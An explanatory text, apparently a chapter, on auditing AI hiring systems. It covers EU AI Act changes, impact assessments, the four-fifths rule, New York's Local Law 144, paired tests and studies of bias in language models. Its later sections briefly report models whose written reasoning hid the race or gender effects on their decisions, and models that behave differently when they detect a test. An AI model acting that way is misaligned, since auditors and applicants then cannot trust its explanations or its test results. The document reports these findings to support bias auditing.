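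The omnibus also changed the content of some duties. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger ones may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Employers and providers must now support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

A new Article 4a allows companies to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Auditors have long needed this, because they cannot compare ethnic groups' selection rates without knowing who belongs to each group. Companies may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards and let no other party receive or access them. Read literally, the last condition would exclude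 an outside auditor, who might have to give the provider her calculation and watch the provider run it. The condition protects applicants' privacy but makes the audit depend more on the provider.

The delay will last longer for systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system sold before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, one unit sold before that date exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider could therefore sell the hiring system to one employer in November 2027 and to hundreds more in 2028 without meeting the high-risk duties, provided it did not change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

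### The first harmonised standard

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the detail that the Act leaves open. The European Commission requests these standards from the European standards organisations, reviews them, and cites them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the law. As the Commission wrote in its request, this presumption extends only to the requirements that the standard covers.

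The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. By then one harmonised standard, EN 18286, existed and the others were still in development. EN 18286 was adopted on 12 July 2026, with legal effect from 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It applies to providers in every sector, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as requirements and guidance for setting up and maintaining a quality management system. An auditor can use it to check whether the provider has procedures, but has no harmonised standard for checking whether the provider's CVs are representative or its recruiters can oversee the ranking.

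Whoever writes the remaining standards will make decisions that legislators avoided. If a standard on bias set a maximum gap between women and men, a technical committee would in effect decide how much inequality a compliant provider may accept. To save time, the standards bodies agreed in October 2025 that these standards could skip the final formal vote if an earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary, and states that comments from the consultation will go into the next version. A trade union that objected to a threshold might therefore see it take effect before its objection was addressed. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed (*Commission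 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### When an updated system becomes a new one

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The exemption for older systems also depends on whether their design has changed. Both rules work only if someone can tell whether an updated system is still the same system.

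Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the Act does implicitly answer this question over time. The first assessment records the system's purpose and requirements, monitoring checks whether the system still meets them, and a substantial modification marks the point where a new system begins. In one of his examples, a hospital uses software to sort emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its output, and the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that nothing important has changed, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

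Under Ferrario's test, a system is still the same one only if it has the same function, has the same requirements (its trustworthiness profile) and meets them equally well (its trustworthiness level). The new fairness constraints and explanations change the hospital software's profile, so it counts as a different system unless its documentation provided for such changes from the start.

Ferrario argues that the Act gives less guidance on whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. Suppose the provider tests the hiring system on one employer's applicants and sells it to forty other employers, each of which adjusts the weight given to experience. An auditor needs to know whether the test covers all forty-one employers' versions. The omnibus, which became law a month after Ferrario presented the paper, makes this question more pressing because its exemption covers later units of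 the same "type and model" but doesn't define that phrase.

Ferrario advises providers to state a system's purpose precisely enough to test and to report its trustworthiness in a standard form, which would help with both questions. His identity test is harder to apply. If the level of trustworthiness has to stay exactly the same, an improvement produces a new system just as a decline does. Ferrario answers that the level can be calculated in a way that is robust to small changes. But he also combines the requirements into one figure, so a rise in accuracy could hide a fall in fairness, as it could with the averaged grades in VDE's specification. An auditor would do better to ask the provider for a permitted range on each requirement. For example, she could check a plan to retrain monthly and withdraw the model if the impact ratio falls below 0.9, whereas a plan that only mentions monthly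 retraining would cover almost any change. Ferrario presents the framework as a conceptual contribution and has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

### Rights impact assessments and HUDERIA

Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The employer with the warehouse is in none of these groups, so it will not have to make an assessment even after December 2027, although a public hospital that used the same system to hire nurses would have to.

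The hospital would have to describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often; who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer; who oversees the system; and what happens if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It would also have to send the results to the supervising authority. Since the omnibus, it may refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the same information, and the Commission's AI Office has to supply a questionnaire. An auditor can easily check whether each item is present, but Article 27 gives no method for deciding how serious a harm is.

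The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has published a human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment for AI systems, known as HUDERIA. It dates from November 2024, and a consolidated edition with supporting materials appeared in April 2026. HUDERIA is voluntary, and the Council says it has no legal effect, even as a guide to interpreting the Council's own treaty on AI. Unlike EU law, that treaty does not sort AI systems into risk levels. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a legal analysis, links this to the treaty's greater abstraction and argues that the treaty's obligations are not necessarily weaker.

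The assessor first collects information about the system's context, design and use to find out where risks might arise. She consults the people who may be affected, assesses each potential harm, and plans how to prevent or reduce it. The OECD notes that she has to repeat the review as the system or its surroundings change. She judges a harm's severity by its scale (how badly it affects a person), scope (how many people it affects) and reversibility (whether anyone can put it right), and then considers how probable it is. The table shows invented entries for a hospital with 2,000 applicants a year.

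| Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Reversibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking marks down career breaks | Loss of a job opportunity | About 300 people a year | Partial: they can reapply, but the post has gone | Likely |
| Blind applicants cannot complete the form | Complete exclusion | About 5 people a year | Good, if the hospital offers another way to apply | Certain until the form changes |
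| Someone steals the CVs, including health details | Exposure of private facts | All 2,000 | None | Unlikely |

This is useful even without numbers, because each harm calls for a different response. The hospital should fix the form at once and test the ranking before relying on it. It can reduce the damage from a theft by storing less data. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* reports that HUDERIA includes a programme to reduce or eliminate the risks found. An auditor can then check whether the hospital did what it planned.

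Many organisations then turn such entries into scores. Suppose the hospital gives the career breaks 3 out of 4 for severity and 3 for probability, and the form 2 and 4. Multiplying puts the career breaks first, with 9 against 8, while adding gives both 6. The idea of a right gives the hospital no basis for choosing between the two methods.

### The objection that rights cannot be scored

Many lawyers object to scoring rights at all. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, claims that a person can make against a policy even if it benefits everyone else. On this view, the low score for the application form is a mistake in principle. The form gets a 2 for severity because it excludes only five people, but each of them is excluded completely, and their small number does not justify this. A score also suggests that enough benefit elsewhere could make up for the violation. Moreover,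 the organisation that wants to use the system usually chooses the scores.

One reply is that the law already combines severity and probability. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the GDPR requires a similar assessment before risky uses of personal data. Courts also weigh most rights against other interests. When a measure restricts a right, they consider whether it serves a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the burden is proportionate. The legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed grading interferences with rights as light, moderate or serious. There is also a practical reason to rank harms, because a hospital that lists thirty possible harms has to decide which to address first.

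The reply justifies using scores to decide what to look at first, but not what to tolerate. Courts that weigh rights must give reasons that the losing side can challenge, and they do not weigh some rights at all, such as the right not to be tortured. EU law also protects the essence of every right in its Charter from any restriction. An auditor can respect this by using scores to set the order of work, while treating probable breaches of law separately, whatever their score. The five blind applicants would then get a usable form even if fixing it came last on the list.

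### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has a numerical threshold. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers selection methods that disadvantage a group, even if the employer intended no harm. In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines that generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of such an effect. A group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate is called the impact ratio.

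Suppose an employer uses the hiring system to fill many posts, and selects 60 of 200 women and 120 of 300 men. The rates are 30% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below 0.80. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by the typical size of chance differences between groups of this size. She uses the overall selection rate, 180 of 500 or 0.36:

z = (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.36 × 0.64 × (1/200 + 1/300)) ≈ 2.3

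If women and men had the same chance of selection, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2% of the time. The US Supreme Court has suggested that differences of more than two or three standard deviations (a z above 2 or 3) make chance an unlikely explanation. The table compares this employer with two others.

| Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
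| 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 6 of 20 (30%) | 12 of 30 (40%) | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| 3,600 of 10,000 (36%) | 4,000 of 10,000 (40%) | 0.90 | 5.8 |

With a tenth of the applicants, the ratio is the same, but a gap of this size would occur by chance nearly half the time. Selecting two more women would remove it. The largest employer passes the four-fifths rule, but chance is a very implausible explanation for its gap. If it had selected women at the men's rate, another 400 would have got through. Under the guidelines, a large gap may mean little when numbers are small, and a smaller gap can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

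A low ratio does not establish discrimination either, because the employer can defend the method by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally good method that excludes fewer women. An auditor who reports only a failing ratio of 0.75 has left out both of these questions. In April 2025 a presidential order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it could not repeal the statute, and applicants can still bring their own claims under it.

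### New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 of 2021, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to disclose impact ratios for automated hiring and promotion tools. An employer may not use such a tool to substantially assist or replace decisions about hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these categories, such as Black women. The auditor cannot have helped develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

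Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without violating that law, though it would be giving evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under Title VII. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. The city's rules also interpret "substantially assist" narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor, or override conclusions drawn from other factors. An employer that regards the ranking as one consideration among several can conclude that the law does not apply to it, so the small number of audits that researchers have found on employers' websites is hard to interpret.

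The rules also have a measurement problem. If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median of the whole sample. Suppose 100 women and 300 men apply for the warehouse job, and 50 women and 150 men score above the median. Both rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But the recruiter invites only the top twenty applicants to interview. If these are 1 woman and 19 men, the interview rates are 1% and 6.3%, and their ratio is 0.16. The auditor would still be correct under the rules to publish 1.00, although that figure does not measure who gets an interview.

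New York also regulates when evidence about one employer's system can be applied to another's. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it also gave the auditor its own data or has never used the tool. This is a workable answer to Ferrario's question about systems in use at the same time, although a new customer with very different applicants could still start with an audit that represents them poorly.

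### EU discrimination law has no single threshold

Under EU law, an apparently neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts people of one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the practice serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The same test applies to ethnicity, age, disability, religion and sexual orientation. The legislation does not specify what ratio between groups' outcomes counts as a particular disadvantage.

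In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. When the rule took effect, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought these figures did not appear to show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified, but added that a smaller gap could count as evidence if it persisted over a long period. An auditor of the hiring system might therefore need several years of selection figures, and would still have no numerical threshold to compare them with.

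In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) examined the European case law and found that judges had chosen comparison groups, evidence and thresholds case by case, often by intuition. They concluded that programmers could not build the legal test into software, and proposed that auditors report standard statistics and leave the judgement to the courts.

With a fixed threshold, employers can tell roughly whether they comply, and rejected applicants can spend less on expert witnesses. But it encourages providers to aim just above it. In the first example, selecting four more women would raise the ratio to exactly 0.80 and leave a gap of eight percentage points. European judges can take this into account, but that makes cases hard to predict. An auditor working under EU law should publish the counts, the ratio and the employer's justification, so that a court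 can apply whatever comparison it thinks right.

Missing evidence can also count against an employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company's pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less on average than men. The Court of Justice held that the employer then had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. The same reasoning seems to apply beyond pay, to a ranking that the employer itself cannot explain.

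### Is a system with acceptable risks trustworthy?

The provider could meet every duty in the AI Act and the hiring system might still not deserve anyone's trust. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) argues that the EU has conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. The Act is meant to promote trustworthy AI, but it does so by sorting systems by risk and requiring providers to reduce the risk to a level they judge acceptable. Experts can decide that a risk is acceptable, but whether applicants have good reason to rely on the system also depends on who runs it, how that organisation has treated them before, and whether they had any say.

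They support this with a review of research on trust in public institutions' use of AI, which shows that trust depends on much besides the level of risk. They conclude that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and is overselling what its rules can achieve. As a result, people might trust a system because of its CE mark when they should not. Their analysis covers the draft Act, but the final version still requires the provider to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

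The Act's origin may explain some of this. The EU adopted it mainly under its power to regulate the single market, and Tropmann-Frick and colleagues argue that it turns trust into a legal construct intended to shape that market. On this view, a trustworthy product is one that companies can sell across borders under the same rules. The Act addresses the applicant's reasons for trust only indirectly, by protecting her rights.

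The best defence of the Act is that a law can require the evidence people need to decide whether to trust something, even though it cannot require them to trust it. Urquhart and colleagues agree that the Act makes trustworthiness a matter of risk management, which they distinguish from an ethical idea of trustworthiness. They see an advantage in this, because a company can sign up to ethical principles and change nothing, whereas a legal duty is backed by penalties. The Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, so its scope is wider than ordinary product safety. It bans some practices outright, even if a provider considers the risk acceptable.

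This defence holds that the label "trustworthy" matters little as long as the duties work, which is largely right for an auditor. A file that shows which harms the provider foresaw, which thresholds it set and why it accepted the remaining risks is more useful to her than a definition of trust. Laux and colleagues are still right about the label, because it encourages applicants to read a CE mark as a judgement made on their behalf, even though for hiring systems it is the provider's judgement about itself.

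The defence also depends on somebody reading the file. Applicants have no general right to see it. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. An equality body that received complaints from women about the warehouse job could then check whether the provider had considered career breaks, what gap it had accepted, and why. If the provider sold the system before December 2027 and has left its design unchanged, the Act will not have required it to record any of this.

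## Experiments on AI systems: paired tests and simulated users

An auditor who finds no record of how the hiring system treats career breaks can run a paired test. She submits two CVs that are identical except for a five-year break in one, and compares their places in the ranking. Social scientists developed paired tests to detect discrimination by employers and landlords, who seldom admit to it and may not know that they discriminate.

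### The résumé experiment

The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh.

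The researchers chose the names from Massachusetts birth records and then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the records, because many people did not see them that way.

| Résumés | Callbacks for white-sounding names | Callbacks for Black-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% |
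| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% |

A white applicant would need to answer about ten advertisements to get one callback, and a Black applicant about fifteen. A white-sounding name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé clearly helped white applicants, but the small improvement for Black applicants could easily be due to chance.

Ordinary employment records cannot show so clearly that names cause the gap. If white applicants get more callbacks in an employer's files, they may also have had better references or some other advantage that the employer saw and the researcher did not. Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned names to the résumés at random, so the two groups had nearly the same education, experience and neighbourhoods, and only the names or chance could explain the gap. With 2,435 résumés in each group, chance would almost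 never produce a gap of 3.2 percentage points.

Earlier researchers had sent pairs of actors to job interviews, but two actors are never quite alike. The actors also know the purpose of the study and may behave in ways that produce the result they expect. Paper applications avoid both problems, but they provide a cruder measure of the outcome. Bertrand and Mullainathan measured callbacks, not job offers or pay.

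### From employers to algorithms

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed testing online platforms in a similar way. One reason they gave was the bias in SABRE, a flight reservation system that American Airlines built and let travel agents use. SABRE often listed American's flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive than other airlines' flights. American's president told Congress that the company had built the system to give its own flights this preference.

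Tests of employers or landlords usually estimate how common discrimination is across a market, whereas an algorithm audit usually examines a single company, which has a reason to resist. Sandvig and colleagues described five designs for algorithm audits, and the table shows how each would apply to the hiring system.

| Design | What the auditor does | Access she needs | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
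| Code review | Reads the ranking software | The provider's code and data | Breach of trade secrets; published code helps people to game the system |
| Survey of users | Asks applicants what happened to them | Willing applicants from every relevant group | Little legal risk, but sensitive questions about health, race or income |
| Scraping | Uses a program to collect pages or results | A website or a programming interface | Breach of the terms of service; computer misuse law |
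| Simulated users ("sock puppets") | Uses a program to submit invented applicants | Accounts that accept applications | The same legal risks, plus putting false data into the system |
| Crowdsourced testers | Recruits many people to submit test applications | Ordinary user accounts | Lower legal risk, but high cost and possibly false data |

Code review can reveal surprisingly little, though it seems the most direct of these methods. Discriminatory software rarely names a group in its code, and a formula's effect depends on its input data. Even after Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed about what that part did. There is even less to read in a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training.

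Surveys and scraping are weak in a different way, as the auditor doesn't control who gets which treatment. If older applicants report worse results, the reason may be that they applied for different jobs. Auditors can regain that control by using simulated users or recruited testers. Sandvig and colleagues preferred recruited testers, mainly because of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which bans unauthorised access to computers. They thought it absurd that using a program to imitate a user might be illegal when paying a person to do the same tasks was not.

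American courts have since reduced this risk. In 2020, in a case that Sandvig and other researchers brought, a federal court concluded that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren* (2021). But a company can still close a researcher's accounts or sue for breach of contract, and other countries have their own laws.

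Fictitious applications also burden other people. The employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study had not agreed to take part, and they spent time on candidates who did not exist. In a live test of the hiring system, an invented applicant who reached the top twenty would push out a real one. The auditor should therefore use a separate copy of the system if she can, and check that it is the same version the employer uses. She should also save every output with its date, because the content that algorithms select changes and is short-lived, as Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) note in a later review also called *Auditing Algorithms*.

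### A paired test of the hiring system

The auditor first decides exactly what to change. A CV may not state a person's sex, but a first name suggests it, so she can test the effect of having a woman's name. She needs a separate test for career breaks, which more women than men take, because a system could ignore names and still mark down CVs with breaks. Testing for age takes more care, because an earlier graduation date combined with the same work history can look like a gap in employment.

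She then chooses, say, forty women's names and forty men's names, so that the result does not depend on a few unusual ones. She asks people what sex, ethnicity and social class each name suggests, and matches the two lists on ethnicity and social class. A third version with no name is useful because comparing only men's and women's names could miss effects common to both. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that some models scored résumés lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, and that others scored them higher.

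The sample should contain many CVs that would rank near twentieth place. The name is less likely to determine whether a very strong or very weak CV reaches the top twenty, so the auditor learns little from them. However, a sample of borderline CVs will show a larger effect than the average applicant would experience, and the auditor should say so in her report.

The auditor measures whether a CV reaches the top twenty. She adds the woman's version to a fixed pool of 399 other CVs, runs the ranking, and then repeats this with the man's version in its place. She runs them separately because two versions in one pool would compete with each other. She also submits some CVs twice unchanged, because a language model can give different answers to the same request.

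Suppose she tests 1,000 pairs and gets these invented results:

| | Man's version in the top twenty | Man's version outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's version in the top twenty | 180 | 30 |
| Woman's version outside it | 50 | 740 |

The men's versions succeed 230 times and the women's 210 times, an impact ratio of 0.91. In 920 pairs the name made no difference, so the evidence of a gap comes from the other 80. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain why these favoured men 50 times and women 30 times:

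χ² = (|50 − 30| − 1)² / (50 + 30) = 361 / 80 ≈ 4.5

If neither sex had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. Many researchers would call that significant, because it is below the usual 5% threshold. But suppose sex is one of ten traits that the auditor tests. Even if none of them has an effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.5%, so the result for sex is no longer significant.

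That does not show that the system treats women and men alike. With 4,000 pairs and the same proportions, χ² would be about 19.5, far beyond the corrected limit. The additional pairs must come from different CVs and vacancies, because twenty copies of one CV with different names are not twenty independent observations. The auditor should write down the traits, outcome and limit she will use before she starts. Otherwise she could try several outcomes and report the one with the most striking result.

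### Language models that judge applicants

Researchers have run many such experiments on language models. An early paper, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024), tested three models that turn documents into lists of numbers and use them to measure how similar the documents are. The researchers added names to 554 résumés, selected the 10% most similar to each job description, and checked whether any group appeared more often than chance would explain. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's names in every test.

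Those percentages count tests, not applicants, and do not show how large the advantage was. They also depend on how common the names are. The white names appeared about five and a half times as often as the Black men's names in a large collection of text, in line with the American population. When Wilson and Caliskan used equally common names, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The first version is closer to what real applicants would experience, but the second better separates the effect of race from the effect of how rare a name is. An auditor who ran only one could easily misunderstand the cause of the difference.

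Newer models often favour the groups that employers have historically disadvantaged. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a white name. They asked for a yes-or-no decision on a telephone interview. They also tested thirteen of the models for gender bias. The table gives some of the gaps in percentage points.

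| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names, not significant after correction | No clear gap |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

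GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured white names or men. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations of models. The later results are consistent enough to support the claim about newer models, but a single model is weak evidence of how the earlier generation behaved.

Small gaps in a simple test can also grow in a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks told models screening job candidates not to discriminate, and found little bias when the instructions contained few other details. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates and women. Removing the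 phrases about diversity from one company's description made little difference.

An auditor who relies on a hiring system's explanations could miss a bias that paired CVs would reveal. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) likewise found that five of seven models favoured women in a hiring task without mentioning gender in their reasoning.

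A model can also treat every group alike because it is bad at the job, and one that chose candidates at random would pass a paired test of names. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore included pairs in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more. When the difference was a single qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate about 90% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B less than half the time. Llama mostly declined to choose, which is less harmful than picking the weaker candidate, but an employer would still have to sort those applicants some other way.

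### Why the direction of bias changes

The results depend heavily on the task. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in a male and a female version for six ethnic groups. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for the male versions in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

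However, that experiment changed the descriptions as well as the names, using words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When Keita and colleagues gave both versions the same descriptions, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four acting as senior experts. Much of the original gap came from the adjectives. The combined result is still useful because men and women may well describe themselves differently on real CVs, but it does not measure the effect of a name alone.

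Results can differ even for the same model. GPT-3.5 favoured men in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, but *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier test, JobFair, which used real, anonymised résumés and found the model biased against men. The versions of the model may have differed as well as the tasks, so the findings do not necessarily contradict each other. An employer could learn little from either about a product that uses GPT-3.5 with different instructions.

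Training is another source of differences. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to reduce bias against minorities went too far, but they did not test this. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of training by comparing ten models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The post-trained models were better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job, but also 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants.

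The models also agreed with one another more often. The share of applicants they consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and reached 21.7% in the worst-affected group. If every large employer in a town uses a language model to rank applicants, buying from different providers might therefore protect job seekers less than one would expect.

The answers a test permits can create an apparent bias. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine models pairs of résumés that differed in a final section on community activities and interests. When the models had to pick a winner, one comparison with Anglo-Australian applicants produced a selection ratio of 0.39, which would look like severe discrimination. But the models tended to choose whichever résumé came first and to prefer one with the section filled in. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94%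 of the time, and the apparent bias disappeared.

Chen and Xiao call the ratio spurious, and it is poor evidence that the models were hostile to an ethnic group. But an employer with twenty interview slots cannot invite everyone who ties for twentieth place. If the hiring system breaks ties by the position or length of the CVs, this affects real applicants, so the auditor has to test for it. She should make the system choose as it does for the employer, and vary the order of the CVs to separate the effect of position from that of background. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring systems in India, cites another experiment in which ties and order had effects as large as those of demographic traits.

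Asking a model to explain its choice does not reliably reduce bias. It removed the racial gap in one of Karvonen and Marks's set-ups, but the gap returned when they told the models to be highly selective. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models and found that asking for reasons reduced bias in some and increased it in others. An auditor therefore has to test the employer's own model, instructions and type of decision instead of relying on general findings about whether language models favour women. She has to test again when any of the three changes.

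### What a paired test can miss

Keita and colleagues note that names give clues about education, income and citizenship as well as ethnicity. An employer who avoids "Lakisha" may therefore be reacting partly to an assumed social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked this with birth records that gave the mothers' education, and found little relationship between a name's social background and its callback rate. A wealthier address also helped Black applicants no more than white ones, although it should have helped them more if employers were mainly worried about class. This makes class an unlikely explanation for most of the callback gap they found, but it doesn't show how a language model interprets names. The auditor could test that by varying names and addresses separately.

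Résumés without names can still contain clues to ethnic background. Chen and Xiao used résumés with no names and identical language skills, and the models still identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time on average. The models' suitability scores hardly differed between groups, so a model that can infer someone's background does not necessarily use it. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, however, mentioning a historically Black college was enough to change some models' decisions. A provider that deletes names still has to test for such effects.

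Artificial CVs tend to be neater than real ones. Castleman and colleagues repeated their test with anonymised CVs that people had posted on Reddit, and the models chose the better candidate less often, by an average of nine percentage points. A provider that tests only with artificial CVs will probably overestimate how well its product works. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, so good results on obviously artificial CVs may not hold in real use.

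An average can hide opposite effects. If a hiring system favours men as warehouse managers and women as nurses, the combined gap could be zero. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, 8.4% of employers favoured white applicants and 3.5% favoured Black applicants, while the rest treated them equally, mostly by calling none of them back. Castleman and colleagues found that models generally chose white men least often, but this pattern weakened or reversed for a sales job that required German. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) notes that Wilson and Caliskan averaged their results by model or occupation, which leaves out differences between individual vacancies.

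Even within one job, names can affect results when the overall gap is zero. If the 80 pairs with different results had split evenly, 40 each way, women and men would have done equally well overall, but the result would still have changed with the name for 80 of the 1,000 CVs. The auditor can compare that number with how often the result changes when she submits an identical CV twice. If it changes just as often, the ranking is unstable. If it hardly ever changes, the names are affecting the results, favouring women on some CVs and men on others.

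Finally, the model is only part of the hiring process. Most of these experiments tested a general-purpose model with the researchers' own instructions, while a commercial product may add filters, scoring rules and its own training. A paired test can show that a woman's name lowers a CV's rank, but not how many women lost an interview because of it. That number depends on who applied and what the recruiter did, which the auditor can learn only from the employer's records.

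## Outcome data from systems in use

Unlike a paired test, an employer's records show who really applied for a job, how the system ranked them and whom the recruiter invited. They may also show later outcomes, such as whether the people hired did the job well.

For most applicants, however, there is no later outcome to record. If the employer hires one of 400 applicants to manage the warehouse, it learns nothing about how the other 399 would have done. If the system ranked good applicants near the bottom, the outcome data won't show those mistakes. Researchers call this common problem selective labels. A court that keeps a defendant in jail cannot learn whether he would have committed a crime if released, and a welfare office finds errors mainly in the applications it investigates. The employer could learn more by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants from below the cut-off, but it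 would have to hire some of them to learn how they perform.

The recorded outcomes may be biased, as they were for the health algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring example in which Sariola and colleagues resampled the data until the groups had equal success rates. The usual fairness measures then seemed to show parity, but when the researchers used data from an audit study instead, a disparity of about 10% remained.

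### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

The best-known dispute over outcome data concerns COMPAS, the score that American courts use to predict reoffending. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes the data and method behind ProPublica's claim that the score is racially biased. ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed by the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial, when the county mainly used the score to decide whom to release. It then matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

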